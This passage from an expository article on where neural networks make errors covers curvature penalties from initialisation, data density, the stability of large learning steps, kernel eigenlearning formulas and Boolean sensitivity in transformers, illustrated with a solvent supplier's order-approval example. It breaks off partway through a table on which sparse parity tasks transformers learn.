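Jin and Montúfar worked out $\zeta$ for common initialisations. If $W$ and $b$ come from normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_b$, the result is

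$$\zeta(x)=\frac{2}{\pi}\,\frac{(\sigma_w\sigma_b)^3}{\bigl(\sigma_w^2x^2+\sigma_b^2\bigr)^2}.$$

With both variances equal to 1, the penalty is proportional to $(1+x^2)^2$, so it is 25 times larger at $x=2$ than at 0. Reducing the variance of $b$ to 0.1 raises that ratio to almost 1,700. If $W$ and $b$ instead come from the same uniform distribution centred on zero, the penalty is constant between $-1$ and 1, where the solution is a natural cubic spline, and grows as $x^4$ outside that range. Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, point out that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, draws these weights from uniform distributions by default.

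The penalty is lowest around the zero of the input scale, wherever the data are. If the supplier feeds raw litres into a network with the unit-variance normal initialisation, the penalty at 70 litres is about 150 times the penalty at 20 litres. Rescaling the orders so that their average is zero would give a quite different map from the same data and network.

How much this matters depends on when training stops. A fully trained network fits every mark, and between closely spaced marks the penalty hardly varies, so the result is close to an ordinary cubic spline. The penalty has more influence in wide gaps, and in networks that stop early. After $t$ steps with a suitably scaled learning rate $\eta$, the learned function is approximately the one that minimises

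$$\sum_j \bigl(g(x_j)-s(x_j)\bigr)^2+\frac{1}{\eta t}\int\frac{1}{\zeta(x)}\bigl(g''(x)-f''(x;\theta_0)\bigr)^2dx.$$

Statisticians call the solution a smoothing spline. It balances error at the training points against a penalty on curvature, and that penalty weakens as training continues. *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function* (Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte, 2019) derives a similar correspondence for networks in which only the output layer is trained.

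This formula gives a rough learning time for each place. Suppose the marks follow a wave $\sin kx$, with $m$ marks per unit of length, and $m$ and $\zeta$ change little over one wavelength. Minimising the sum shows that the network has learned half the wave's height when $\eta t = k^4/(m\,\zeta(x))$. Under the unit-variance normal initialisation, a wave at $x=2$ therefore takes 25 times as long to learn as the same wave at $x=0$ with equal data density.

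### Data density sets the pace

Basri and colleagues studied the role of the data density $m$ in more detail. They used the constant neural tangent kernel, in which corrections from neighbouring examples add up, so twice as many neighbours give twice the correction.

They solved the problem exactly on a circle divided into regions, each with a constant data density $p$. In such a region, an eigenfunction $f$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ satisfies

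$$f''(x)=-\frac{p}{\pi\lambda}f(x).$$

The solutions are waves of frequency $k$, where $k^2=p/(\pi\lambda)$ and $p$ is the data density. Learning time is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue $\lambda$, so it grows as $k^2/p$. A wave of frequency 2 where the density is 4/7 takes as long to learn as a wave of frequency 1 where the density is 1/7. Extra data can make up for high frequency, but learning a wave of ten times the frequency in the same time takes a hundred times the density.

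The time grows as $k^2$ here and as $k^4$ in the smoothing-spline estimate because the learning happens in different layers. Basri and colleagues trained only the hidden layer in their two-layer analysis, while Jin and Montúfar's networks learn almost entirely through the output weights. Forecasting learning times therefore requires knowing which layer does most of the learning.

To test the formula, Basri and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a circle with three regions whose data densities were in the ratio 1:2:4. The measured learning speeds were in the ratio 1:1.96:3.89. Speed was therefore nearly proportional to density, as predicted, and the network lagged where data were sparse.

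The fit was worse on the surface of a sphere, where they conjectured that the learning time grows as $k^3/p$. When one hemisphere was two, three or four times as dense as the other, the network learned the denser one only 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99 times as fast. They attributed the shortfall to sensitivity to sampling. That may be right, but a speed proportional to $p^{0.8}$ would also fit all three measurements well, so the sphere results don't establish that density has a linear effect. The formula for higher dimensions, $k^d/p$, is also a conjecture.

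Uneven data density complicates early stopping, which developers use to halt training after the network has learned the signal but before it learns the noise. Basri and colleagues trained a network on the sum of a slow wave and a fast one, with dense data on one side and sparse data on the other. The network needed 40 epochs to fit the slow wave on the sparse side, and by then it had learned most of the fast wave on the dense side. If the fast wave were noise, no single stopping time would suit both sides.

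Suppose small orders are 100 times as common as large ones in the supplier's records. In the time the network takes to learn a pattern of frequency $k$ among the large orders, it can learn one of frequency $10k$ among the small ones. If training stops early, the network may copy the clerks' mistakes on small orders while still smoothing out real rules for large ones.

The supplier could correct for this by counting rare examples more heavily. In *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data*, Yu, Yang and Townsend (2022) proved that if developers weight each example's loss by roughly one over the local data density, two-layer networks learn frequencies at the rates the theory gives for evenly spread data, up to an error from approximating an integral by a sum. But a lone mark in a sparse region then counts for a lot, even if the clerk got it wrong.

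### Large steps move the roughness to the edges

All these results assume small training steps. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021) studied large steps in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, and their result nearly reverses the predicted locations of error for the normal initialisation.

Near a minimum of the loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies a small displacement from it by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ now stands for the sharpness of the minimum, meaning how fast the slope of the loss grows as the parameters move away. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=25$, the multiplier is $-1.5$, so every step overshoots the minimum and lands further away. Gradient descent can settle only where the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$, so larger steps rule out more minima.

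Sharpness depends on where the function bends. A bend in the middle of the data requires a unit that is active on many examples, so a small change to its weights shifts many outputs at once and the loss rises steeply. A bend near the edge can come from a unit that is active on only a few examples, and the loss barely notices it. For a network that fits every mark, Mulayoff and colleagues derived the limit

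$$\int |f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx\le\frac1\eta-\frac12.$$

The weight $g(x)$ (not the spline $g$ above) depends on how many training inputs lie beyond $x$ and how far beyond it they are, on whichever side gives the smaller value. To the right of $x$, for an input $X$ picked at random from the training set, the expression is

$$P(X>x)^2\;\mathbb E[X-x\mid X>x]\;\sqrt{1+\mathbb E[X\mid X>x]^2}.$$

For inputs spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, this makes $g(x)$ roughly proportional to $(1-|x|)^3$. Bending gets much cheaper towards the edges, whereas the normal initialisation makes it more expensive:

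| Input | Curvature penalty, unit-variance normal initialisation (centre = 1) | Stability weight, evenly spread data (centre = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.0012 |

The solvent model illustrates the limit. Suppose 0 to 100 litres is rescaled to the range from $-1$ to 1, correct marks are spread densely and evenly, and the score rises from 0 to 1 between 68 and 69 litres and falls back between 71 and 72. The drum exception contributes about 6.6 to the integral, and the slide from approval to refusal adds about 0.4. With a step size of 0.1, the integral can be as large as 9.5, so a network that fits everything can be stable. With a step size of 0.2, the limit is only 4.5, so gradient descent cannot settle on a network that reproduces the exception exactly, however wide the network is. If the same exception were centred on 95 litres, it would contribute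 only about 0.04, and the step size would hardly matter.

*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the limit to networks that don't fit every label by adding a term that grows with the remaining training loss. In an example with $n$ evenly spaced inputs and labels that are pure noise, gradient descent can't settle on a network that fits all the labels unless the step size shrinks as $1/n^2$. Large steps therefore protect against fitting noise, except near the edges of the data, where $g$ is too small to constrain the function. For evenly spread data, the guarantee covers the middle two-thirds of the range. In the paper's simulations, larger steps produced functions with fewer kinks. This helped up to a point, but steps that were too large left the network unable to follow the target.

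Two other studies give some support. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) extends the theory to several inputs and reports that the stability bound predicted well how step size affects stability and generalisation on the MNIST digits. *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors* (2026) plots the second derivative against $g$ for networks that learn a distribution over their weights, but it uses only three training points, so the plot illustrates the measure without testing it.

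### Why the maps disagree

Jin and Montúfar's map assumes tiny steps and kinks that stay put, and it penalises bending only lightly wherever the initialisation left plenty of kinks. The stability limit assumes nothing about where the kinks started or how far they moved, and it restricts bending only lightly wherever bending affects few examples. With a step size of 0.001 the limit is almost 1,000, which rules out very little, so the theorems do not contradict each other but describe different kinds of training run.

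They also differ in strength. Jin and Montúfar identify the function the network will learn, whereas the stability limit only rules out some functions. It allows roughness near the edges but doesn't require it, so Mulayoff and colleagues say only that a trained model "tends to be smoother" at the centre of the training distribution.

The shape of the bends also differs. Suppose the slope changes by 1 at a constant rate. Over a stretch of length 1, the integral of the second derivative's square and the integral of its absolute value are both 1. Over a stretch of length 0.1, the first integral is 10 and the second is still 1. Very wide networks trained with small steps therefore spread their bends out, while large steps can leave a few sharp kinks joined by straight pieces.

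According to Qiao and colleagues, most practical training runs either reach the limit of stability or stop before fitting all the data. That makes the stability account look closer to ordinary practice, but the proofs cover only plain gradient descent on networks with one hidden layer.

Small steps alone don't guarantee a cubic spline either. Williams and colleagues showed that kinks can move a long way even then, depending on how large the weights in the two layers are at the start. For a unit with input weight $a$, bias $b$ and output weight $c$, the quantity

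$$\delta=c^2-a^2-b^2$$

stays constant throughout training in the limit of very small steps. If $\delta$ is very negative, the output weight does nearly all the moving, the kink stays put, and wide networks with a uniform initialisation learn cubic splines. If $\delta$ is large and positive, the kink itself moves.

Moving kinks tend to collect at training inputs. The force on a kink changes gradually while the kink moves between two inputs, but abruptly when it crosses one. If the forces on both sides of an input point towards it, the kink gets stuck there. Williams and colleagues found that this happens where the current error is large and has the opposite sign to a weighted average of the errors around it. A lone correct mark at 70 litres is such a place, because the network's score is too low there and too high on both sides.

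In the extreme case the network draws straight lines between the marks, so the second derivative governs its error again. The difference is easy to see with correct marks at 0, 20, 40, 60, 70, 80 and 100 litres, if the cubic-spline network has a constant curvature penalty over the whole range:

| Order (litres) | Target | Straight lines (kinks move to the marks) | Cubic spline (kinks stay put) |
|---|---|---|---|
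| 30 | 1 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 68 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.91 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | −0.42 |

Both learners extend the drum exception to orders that are slightly too small for it. The cubic spline also falls below zero at 90 litres and has large errors on 50-litre orders, because it can't change direction at 70 litres without bending elsewhere. A forecaster who knew the target, the marks and the architecture, but not the relative size of the starting weights, would roughly predict the errors near 70 litres but not the ones further away.

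When Williams and colleagues raised $\delta$ in networks fitting a sine wave, the learned function changed from a smooth curve to a chain of nearly straight pieces, with kinks clustered at the training inputs. With very negative $\delta$, the learned function approached the cubic spline as the networks got wider. Neither regime had a clear advantage in one dimension.

### Many inputs and neural shattering

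With $d$ inputs, a ReLU unit bends along a flat surface of dimension $d-1$. Jin and Montúfar's penalty then applies to the total bending across each surface, so it no longer assigns a single number to each input. The stability limit still holds, but it gives much weaker protection.

*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) derives the weight for data spread evenly through a ball of radius 1. For a unit with $d$ inputs whose kink lies at distance $t$ from the centre, the weight is proportional to $(1-t)^{d+2}$ near the surface, which agrees with the cube found above for $d=1$. If the weight were exactly $(1-t)^{d+2}$ throughout the ball, a kink halfway out would have a weight of 0.125 with one input and about 0.0002 with ten.

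In high dimensions, most of the data also lie near the edge. If data are spread evenly through a ball, the outer tenth of the radius contains a tenth of them in one dimension and about 65% in ten. A unit can be active only on the few examples in a small cap near the surface, and use large weights to fit their noise without making the minimum too sharp. The number of directions in which such caps can be cut grows exponentially with dimension. The paper calls this neural shattering because the units break the dataset into small pieces.

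In the main demonstration, the true function was linear in its ten inputs, so any bend in the learned function was an error. Liang and colleagues trained a network of 2,048 units on 512 examples with noise of variance 1. With a step size of 0.9, each unit ended up active on at most about 10% of the data, and the mean squared error, apparently measured against the true function, was about 1.1, so the network had roughly copied the noise. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, which penalises large weights directly, the error was about 0.055. This comparison changes both the step size and the weight decay, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

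They also varied the amount of data, $n$. With five inputs and no weight decay, the error fell roughly as $n^{-0.1}$, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data. With weight decay, it fell faster than $n^{-0.5}$, so four times as much data was enough to halve it.

This failure is a problem for the simple error map. The target had no curvature and the data were evenly spread, so neither curvature nor local density would have predicted it.

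Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, suggest a better quantity for this regime, half-space depth. An input's depth is the smallest share of the data that any flat cut through that input leaves on one side. The stability limit strongly restricts bending at deep inputs but barely restricts it at shallow ones. Depth differs from density, since a tight cluster on the outskirts of the data can be dense but shallow. The supplier could calculate depth before training because it depends only on the inputs.

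Their theory also explains why the guarantee can be stronger for real data than for data in a ten-dimensional ball. If the data lie on a few flat pieces of low dimension, the guarantee depends on the dimension of those pieces and not on the number of input variables. The guarantee fails completely if the data all lie on the surface of a sphere, because a stable network can then fit any labels, including noise.

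### Tests at sharp fronts

Researchers who use neural networks to solve physics equations have seen these location effects on harder problems. A physics-informed neural network takes a position and a time and outputs a quantity such as pressure. Its loss measures how badly the output violates the governing equation at chosen points. Many such equations have solutions with shocks, which are narrow fronts where the quantity changes abruptly. The simple map predicts that errors will gather at the front, because the curvature is very high there.

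Physics-informed neural networks tend to make errors at sharp transitions. *Challenges and Advancements in Modeling Shock Fronts with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025), a review, describes overly smooth solutions that miss the front and names spectral bias, a preference for low frequencies, as one cause. Lei, Exposito and Mao (2025), in *Discontinuity-aware KAN-based physics-informed neural networks*, also report reduced accuracy at sharp transitions. The review adds that the losses used to train these networks penalise very sharp changes and rely on derivatives that don't exist at a true jump, so a network without spectral bias could miss the front too.

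Otmani, Azzouz and colleagues (2026), in *A Gaussian-based spatially weighted loss formulation for Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Shocks*, focused training on the shock front by giving extra weight to the loss in a small region that moved during training towards wherever the equation was most violated. They did not tell the network where the shock was or add any training points. On Burgers' equation, a standard test problem for shocks, the overall error fell from about 45% to 13% for a stationary shock and from 33% to 14% for a moving one. In a two-dimensional gas problem with four interacting shocks, the largest error in density fell from 1.08 to 0.62.

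The size of the improvement suggests that much of the original error came from giving the front too little weight. The improvement is weaker evidence for the theories of inductive bias, since an engineer unfamiliar with spectral bias would also have expected errors at a shock. A harder test would use the curvature, the spacing of the points and the initialisation to predict the size of the error at each position, and compare those predictions with the simple rule that errors are largest where the solution is steepest. None of these studies reports such a comparison.

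## Calculating expected error from the data and the target

Someone planning to train a model rarely knows where every training example will fall. The solvent supplier might know only that there will be about 50 past orders, spread evenly over the range. Physicists and statisticians have worked out the expected error in that situation, averaged over all possible training sets.

Their formulas apply to kernel ridge regression, which fits a function using a fixed kernel $K$:

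$$\hat f(x)=\sum_j a_j K(x,x_j),\qquad a=(K+\delta I)^{-1}y.$$

In the second equation, $K$ is the table of kernel values between training inputs and $y$ is the list of labels. A larger ridge $\delta$ gives a simpler function that fits the labels less closely, and at $\delta=0$ the function fits every label. If $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, the result with no ridge is essentially what an infinitely wide network computes after training to convergence. A positive ridge has much the same effect as stopping training early.

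### Learnability

Peter Sollich derived a formula for the expected error in 2001. Around 2020, several groups reached the same result for wide networks. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) used a method from statistical physics in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, and Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues (2020) used random matrix theory in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) give the simplest version in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, and this section uses their notation.

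Write the training signal as a sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions, $s(x)=\sum_i v_i\phi_i(x)$, with each $\phi_i$ scaled so that its mean square over the data is 1. Averaged over training sets, the method recovers a fraction $L_i$ of each coefficient $v_i$. This fraction is the learnability:

$$L_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue, and $\kappa$ is a single number shared by all the eigenfunctions. With $\kappa=0.1$, eigenvalues of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give learnabilities of about 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09. The number of training examples $n$ fixes $\kappa$ through the equation

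$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}+\frac{\delta}{\kappa}=n.$$

With no ridge, the learnabilities therefore add up to exactly $n$, the number of training examples. This total is the same for every kernel, so a kernel that is better at learning some patterns must be worse at learning others.

The expected squared error on new inputs is

$$\mathcal E=\underbrace{\frac{n}{n-\sum_i L_i^2}}_{\text{overfitting factor}}\Bigl(\sum_i(1-L_i)^2v_i^2+\epsilon^2\Bigr),$$

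where $\epsilon^2$ is the variance of random noise in the labels, including the test labels. The sum in brackets is the part of the signal that the method fails to learn on average. The factor in front is always above 1, because a learner with limited data also picks up patterns that aren't there.

For a worked case, take inputs spread evenly around a circle, no noise, no ridge, and an eigenvalue of $1/k^2$ for frequency $k$ (and 1 for the constant function). Then $\kappa$ is roughly $(\pi/n)^2$, so ten random examples give a $\kappa$ of about 0.1 and an overfitting factor of about 1.95. If the target consists of one eigenfunction with coefficient 1, the expected errors are:

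| Eigenvalue | Frequency | Learnability | Unlearned part | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | between 3 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 1.61 |

Always predicting 0 would give an error of 1, so training on ten examples of the frequency-10 wave is worse than training on none. Simon and colleagues explain this kind of result as the learner fitting easier patterns to data from a hard one, which produces confident but wrong predictions.

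The limit on total learnability also implies that a class of kernels must fail at certain tasks. In the parity task, the input is a string of $d$ bits and the answer depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even. For a kernel that treats all directions in input space alike, as the neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network does, parity has the smallest learnability among $2^{d-1}$ patterns when $d$ is odd. With $n$ training examples, its learnability is therefore at most $n/2^{d-1}$. With 21 bits, reducing the squared error to a quarter takes at least 524,288 examples.

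The limit on total learnability is a theorem, but Simon and colleagues derive the error formula by assuming that the eigenfunctions' values at a random input are independent Gaussian variables, which is false for any real dataset. The formula's predictions still closely matched the results of kernel regression and of networks with four hidden layers, both on artificial inputs and on pairs of classes from the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. In one experiment, the predictions held even for networks only 20 units wide.

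Canatar and colleagues used the formula to explain why some tasks are harder than others. Telling 0s from 1s takes fewer examples than telling 8s from 9s, although the kernel's eigenvalues are very similar on the two sets of digits. The difference comes from the targets' coefficients, because more of the 0-versus-1 target falls on eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues.

### An error map for the average training set

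The same quantities give an error map. Since the average learned coefficient is $L_iv_i$, the average shortfall at input $x$ is

$$s(x)-\mathbb E[\hat f(x)]=\sum_i(1-L_i)\,v_i\,\phi_i(x).$$

If the training signal differs from the intended target at $x$, that difference comes on top.

Suppose the supplier has 50 correctly marked orders at random positions. As before, treat 0 to 100 litres as a loop, and let the target be 1 for drum orders from 69 to 71 litres and 0 elsewhere. With eigenvalues of $1/k^2$ and no ridge, $\kappa$ is about 0.004, and waves of frequency 16 are half learned. This kernel happens to join neighbouring marks with almost perfectly straight lines, so it is possible to calculate the true averages and check the formula against them:

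| Quantity | Formula | Straight lines between random marks |
|---|---|---|
| Average score at 70 litres (target 1) | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Average score at 68 litres (target 0) | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Mean squared error over all orders | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Standard deviation of the score at 70 litres | 0.08 | about 0.4 |
| Standard deviation of the score at 20 litres | 0.08 | 0 |

The average scores are close, but the standard deviations, which measure how much the score varies from one training set to another, are badly wrong. The formula spreads this variation evenly around the loop because it treats the eigenfunctions as independent, which discards the information about where the variation occurs. At 20 litres, the model can't be wrong, because it draws a line between two correct marks of 0. At 70 litres, the score is 0 whenever the training set contains no drum order, which is true of over a third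 of training sets. One-dimensional inputs are probably a harsh test of the independence assumption. Still, the supplier will train one model on one set of orders, and few of the models that could result would score near the average of 0.63.

To calculate the expected error, a forecaster needs the kernel, the number of examples, the ridge and the distribution of inputs, which shapes the eigenfunctions. Above all, the forecaster needs the target itself, because the coefficients $v_i$ describe the correct answer for every input. Specialists therefore call the error formula the "omniscient risk estimator". The supplier can meet this requirement because it can write the rule down and only wants to know what a network will learn from it, but nobody can write down the rule for photographs.

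Jacot and colleagues avoided this problem for the average error. Their estimator uses only the training labels and the kernel values between training inputs, and it predicted the error well on 2,000 MNIST digits and on 1,000 records from a particle-physics dataset. However, it doesn't show how the error varies across inputs.

### Predicting the eigenfunctions of real images

Even with a known target, the calculation requires the kernel's eigenfunctions. The usual method is to compute the kernel between thousands of inputs and decompose the resulting matrix, which produces numerical results that offer little insight. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull et al., 2025) replaces this step with an explicit formula.

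The formula starts from the principal components of the data, the independent directions along which the inputs vary. Let $\gamma_i$ be the variance along direction $i$, and $z_i$ an input's position along it, rescaled to have variance 1. The proposed eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials in these positions. The first few Hermite polynomials are $1$, $z$ and $(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$. A product of degree $\alpha_1$ in $z_1$, $\alpha_2$ in $z_2$ and so on has the approximate eigenvalue

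$$\lambda = c_\ell\,\gamma_1^{\alpha_1}\gamma_2^{\alpha_2}\cdots,\qquad \ell=\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\cdots,$$

where $c_\ell$ depends on the kernel and the typical length of an input. Suppose the first two variances are 1 and 0.1, and $c_\ell$ starts at 1 and falls tenfold with each degree:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 0.1 |
| $z_2$ | 0.01 |
| $(z_1^2-1)/\sqrt2$ | 0.01 |
| $z_1z_2$ | 0.001 |

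A curved rule along the main direction is then exactly as hard to learn as a straight rule along a direction with a tenth of the variance.

Hermite polynomials appear because a wide kernel, one that changes little over the range of the data, gives almost all its weight to the constant function, much less to linear functions, still less to quadratic ones, and so on. Eigenfunctions must also be uncorrelated over the data. Since $z^2$ is correlated with the constant, the quadratic eigenfunction has to be $z^2-1$. For Gaussian data, repeating this for higher degrees produces the Hermite polynomials. Karkada and colleagues prove that the approximation becomes exact for Gaussian data in two limits: a very wide Gaussian kernel, and a kernel whose $c_\ell$ fall off very fast.

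Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro have since proved in *Learning between the peaks* (2026) that the eigenvalue formula is accurate for polynomial kernels on Gaussian data, provided the variance is spread over more and more directions as the number of inputs grows. They also calculate how much uneven variances reduce the number of examples needed. If there are 1,000 input directions and the variance of the $j$-th falls as $1/\sqrt j$, a quadratic pattern along the main directions takes on the order of 1,000 examples to learn, compared with a million if all the variances were equal.

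For real data, the method of Karkada and colleagues uses the covariance matrix, which holds the variances and correlations of the pixels, and the target's expansion in Hermite polynomials. The expansion requires labels, so the phrase "only raw data statistics" slightly overstates how little the method needs. They estimated the expansion from 80,000 labelled samples, using up to 30,000 polynomials. Real images aren't quite Gaussian, so the polynomials overlap, and measuring how strongly each one correlates with the labels counts some of the signal twice. They fixed this by removing the overlaps one polynomial at a time. They concede that recovering the whole expansion is as hard as the original learning problem, but they only need an expansion good enough to predict a learner that has no more data than they do.

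They first checked the predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions against numerical ones for three combinations of kernel and dataset:

- a Gaussian kernel on CIFAR-5m, over five million generated images resembling CIFAR-10
- a Laplace kernel, which has a sharp peak where its two inputs coincide, on SVHN, photographs of house numbers
- the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network on ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

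Agreement was good in all three. The predicted learning curves, which show test error against the number of training examples, also closely followed the measured ones. The targets included single polynomials and real distinctions such as vehicles versus animals or even versus odd house numbers. For polynomial targets, the method also predicted the actual number of examples needed to bring the error down to 0.5, not just its rate of growth. Predictions that assumed equal variance in every direction were clearly wrong.

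These are good results for a theory applied to real photographs, but the tests cover only the average error over all images. They don't show whether the corresponding error map identifies the images that the method gets wrong.

Karkada and colleagues show three conditions under which the approximation fails. If the kernel is too narrow, the higher-degree patterns are no longer much weaker than the lower ones, and the predicted eigenvalues become inaccurate. Kernels with a sharp peak, including the ReLU network's, also need data that vary in many directions, as measured by the effective dimension $(\sum_i\gamma_i)^2/\sum_i\gamma_i^2$. A value of about 20 is usually enough. To reach it, the researchers partly evened out the variances of the SVHN and ImageNet images. They also scaled every image to the same length. Without this scaling, the predictions for the Laplace kernel on real targets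 failed.

The data must also be "Gaussian enough", a condition nobody has defined precisely. Agreement was best on CIFAR-10 and got steadily worse on SVHN, MNIST and a table of mushroom characteristics. The approximation improves as images become more complex, but the supplier's order forms look more like the mushroom table, so it may be less accurate for them.

The results so far apply to fixed kernels, but practical networks learn features, which means their internal representations adapt to the task. Karkada and colleagues tested whether the predicted order of learning still holds for such networks. They trained each ReLU network, with two hidden layers of 8,192 units, on a single Hermite polynomial of either Gaussian data or CIFAR-5m images, and recorded the training time needed to reduce the error to 0.1. Polynomials with smaller predicted eigenvalues $\lambda$ took longer to learn,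 as expected, but the time grew as $1/\sqrt\lambda$ rather than the $1/\lambda$ of a fixed kernel. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore took about 10 times as long to learn, instead of 100 times. Changing the width, depth, learning rate or batch size did not affect the exponent of 0.5, but pushing the networks towards even stronger feature learning lowered it to about 0.4.

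This is the best evidence so far that the kernel theory is informative about ordinary networks. It suggests that a forecaster can trust the predicted ranking of patterns more than the predicted gaps between them. But each network was given only one pattern to learn, and in a real task, learning one pattern could change how fast the network learns another.

### What averages leave out

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) presents work of this kind as the beginning of a general theory, which it calls learning mechanics by analogy with physics. Its 14 authors include Bordelon, Jacot, Karkada and Turnbull, so much of the evidence comes from the people making the case. Besides solvable models such as kernel regression, the paper cites simplifications that appear in very large networks, empirical regularities such as scaling laws, a growing understanding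 of training settings such as the learning rate, and behaviour that recurs across architectures and datasets.

They expect the theory to describe "coarse aggregate statistics" and to aim for accurate predictions of the average case, not guarantees about the worst. They don't want it to describe everything, because they think a map as detailed as the world would be useless. They acknowledge that fixed-kernel models leave out feature learning and so often overestimate how much data a network needs. They also list as unsolved whether deep networks minimise some definite kind of complexity, which we would presumably need to know to build a general error map.

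Simon and colleagues also answer people who think no such theory is possible. One objection is that researchers have tried for decades without success. They reply that the phenomena to be explained appeared only recently, with large networks, that experiments on these networks are cheap and quick, and that major sciences usually took several decades too. These are fair reasons to keep trying, but they would be equally true if the project were going to fail.

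They give a more concrete answer to the complaint that solvable models are primitive compared with large language models. They agree that a theory of the whole model is a long way off, but point out that partial theories are already useful. One lets developers tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one. To those who say that only a model's high-level behaviour matters, they reply that deep learning needs study at several levels, which they compare to physics, biology and psychology. They acknowledge that learning mechanics is the level furthest from a model's goals and personality.

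The paper predicts that human experts will stay involved, though others argue that AI will understand itself before people do. It adds that people overseeing AI systems will need a theory they can follow. This second point holds whether people or AI discover the theory.

The formulas predict only average error, so even an excellent forecast wouldn't reveal that a model fails on one input in a million. Estimating the target from more labels doesn't help much, because a random sample of 80,000 labelled inputs, as many as Karkada and colleagues used, has only about an 8% chance of containing even one such input. The formulas also assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, but a user searching for a failure doesn't choose inputs that way.

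If someone has already thought of a rare failure, its coefficients can go into the calculation. If the supplier's drum exception covered only one order in a million, the error map for 10,000 random orders would put the average score on those orders at about 0.01 instead of 1. The supplier would know before training that the model would almost certainly miss the exception. *The Eigenlearning Framework* closes with a similar proposal to construct a problem with both a desired function and an undesirable but "simpler" alternative, and ask which one a kernel method will learn.

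## Which inputs language models get wrong

For language models, theorists count how many single-symbol changes to an input would change the correct answer. This count is the function's sensitivity at that input. They use it because text has no scale like litres along which the correct answer could oscillate.

### Sensitivity and degree

Most of the theory deals with strings of bits, and average sensitivity is the mean number of bits whose flip would change the output, taken over all strings of a given length. Suppose an order form has three yes/no boxes. A majority rule approves the order if at least two boxes are ticked, and a parity rule approves it if an even number are ticked.

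| Form | Flips that change the answer, majority | Flips that change the answer, parity |
|---|---|---|
| No ticks, or three | 0 | 3 |
| One tick or two (six forms) | 2 | 3 |
| Average over all eight forms | 1.5 | 3 |

No function is more sensitive than parity, because flipping any box on any form changes the answer. Majority is sensitive only near a tie. On forms with 101 boxes, majority has a sensitivity of 51 when 51 boxes are ticked and 0 when 60 are ticked. The average sensitivity across these forms is 101 for parity but only about 8 for majority, and majority's average grows roughly as the square root of the number of boxes. If a model makes its mistakes where the target is sensitive, its errors on majority should occur mostly on forms near a tie.

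Degree is the counterpart of frequency. If we write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$, every function of bits is a weighted sum of parities over groups of bits, much as a curve on a circle is a sum of waves. For three bits,

$$\text{majority}=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3,\qquad \text{parity}=x_1x_2x_3.$$

A term's degree is the number of bits it multiplies together. The average sensitivity is the sum over all terms of the squared weight times the degree. For majority this gives $3\times\frac14\times1+\frac14\times3=1.5$, as in the table. A high-degree term changes sign when any one of its many bits changes, so it varies quickly from one string to its neighbours.

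### What transformers learn easily

Today's large language models are transformers, which process all positions of a text together. Their attention layers let each position take a weighted average of information from the others. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time, in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*.

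The first experiments used untrained networks. Flipping one input bit changes the output of a randomly chosen function of bits about half the time. Transformers with weights drawn uniformly between $-10$ and $10$ mostly computed functions far less sensitive to such flips, and less sensitive than those of LSTMs. With the starting weights that developers use in practice, both architectures computed functions of low sensitivity, but the transformers' functions were still less sensitive.

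Next they trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings, each labelled by a coin toss, until both fitted every label. Sensitivity rose during training, which resembles the spectral bias of networks with continuous inputs. The transformers learned less sensitive functions than the LSTMs.

LSTMs easily learned parity when the answer depended on all 40 input bits, but transformers failed. When the answer depended on only 4 of the 40 bits, transformers learned it from 30,000 examples, even with 5% to 20% of the training labels flipped. The LSTMs memorised those examples and did little better than chance on new ones.

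Sensitivity doesn't fully explain the transformers' record, though:

| Task | Average sensitivity | Did transformers learn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 5 bits out of 200 | 1.9 | Yes |
| Parity of 4 bits out of 40 | 4 | Yes |
| Parity of 5 bits out of 100 | 5 | No |
| Parity of all 20 bits | 20 | Yes |
| Parity of all 40 bits | 40 | No |

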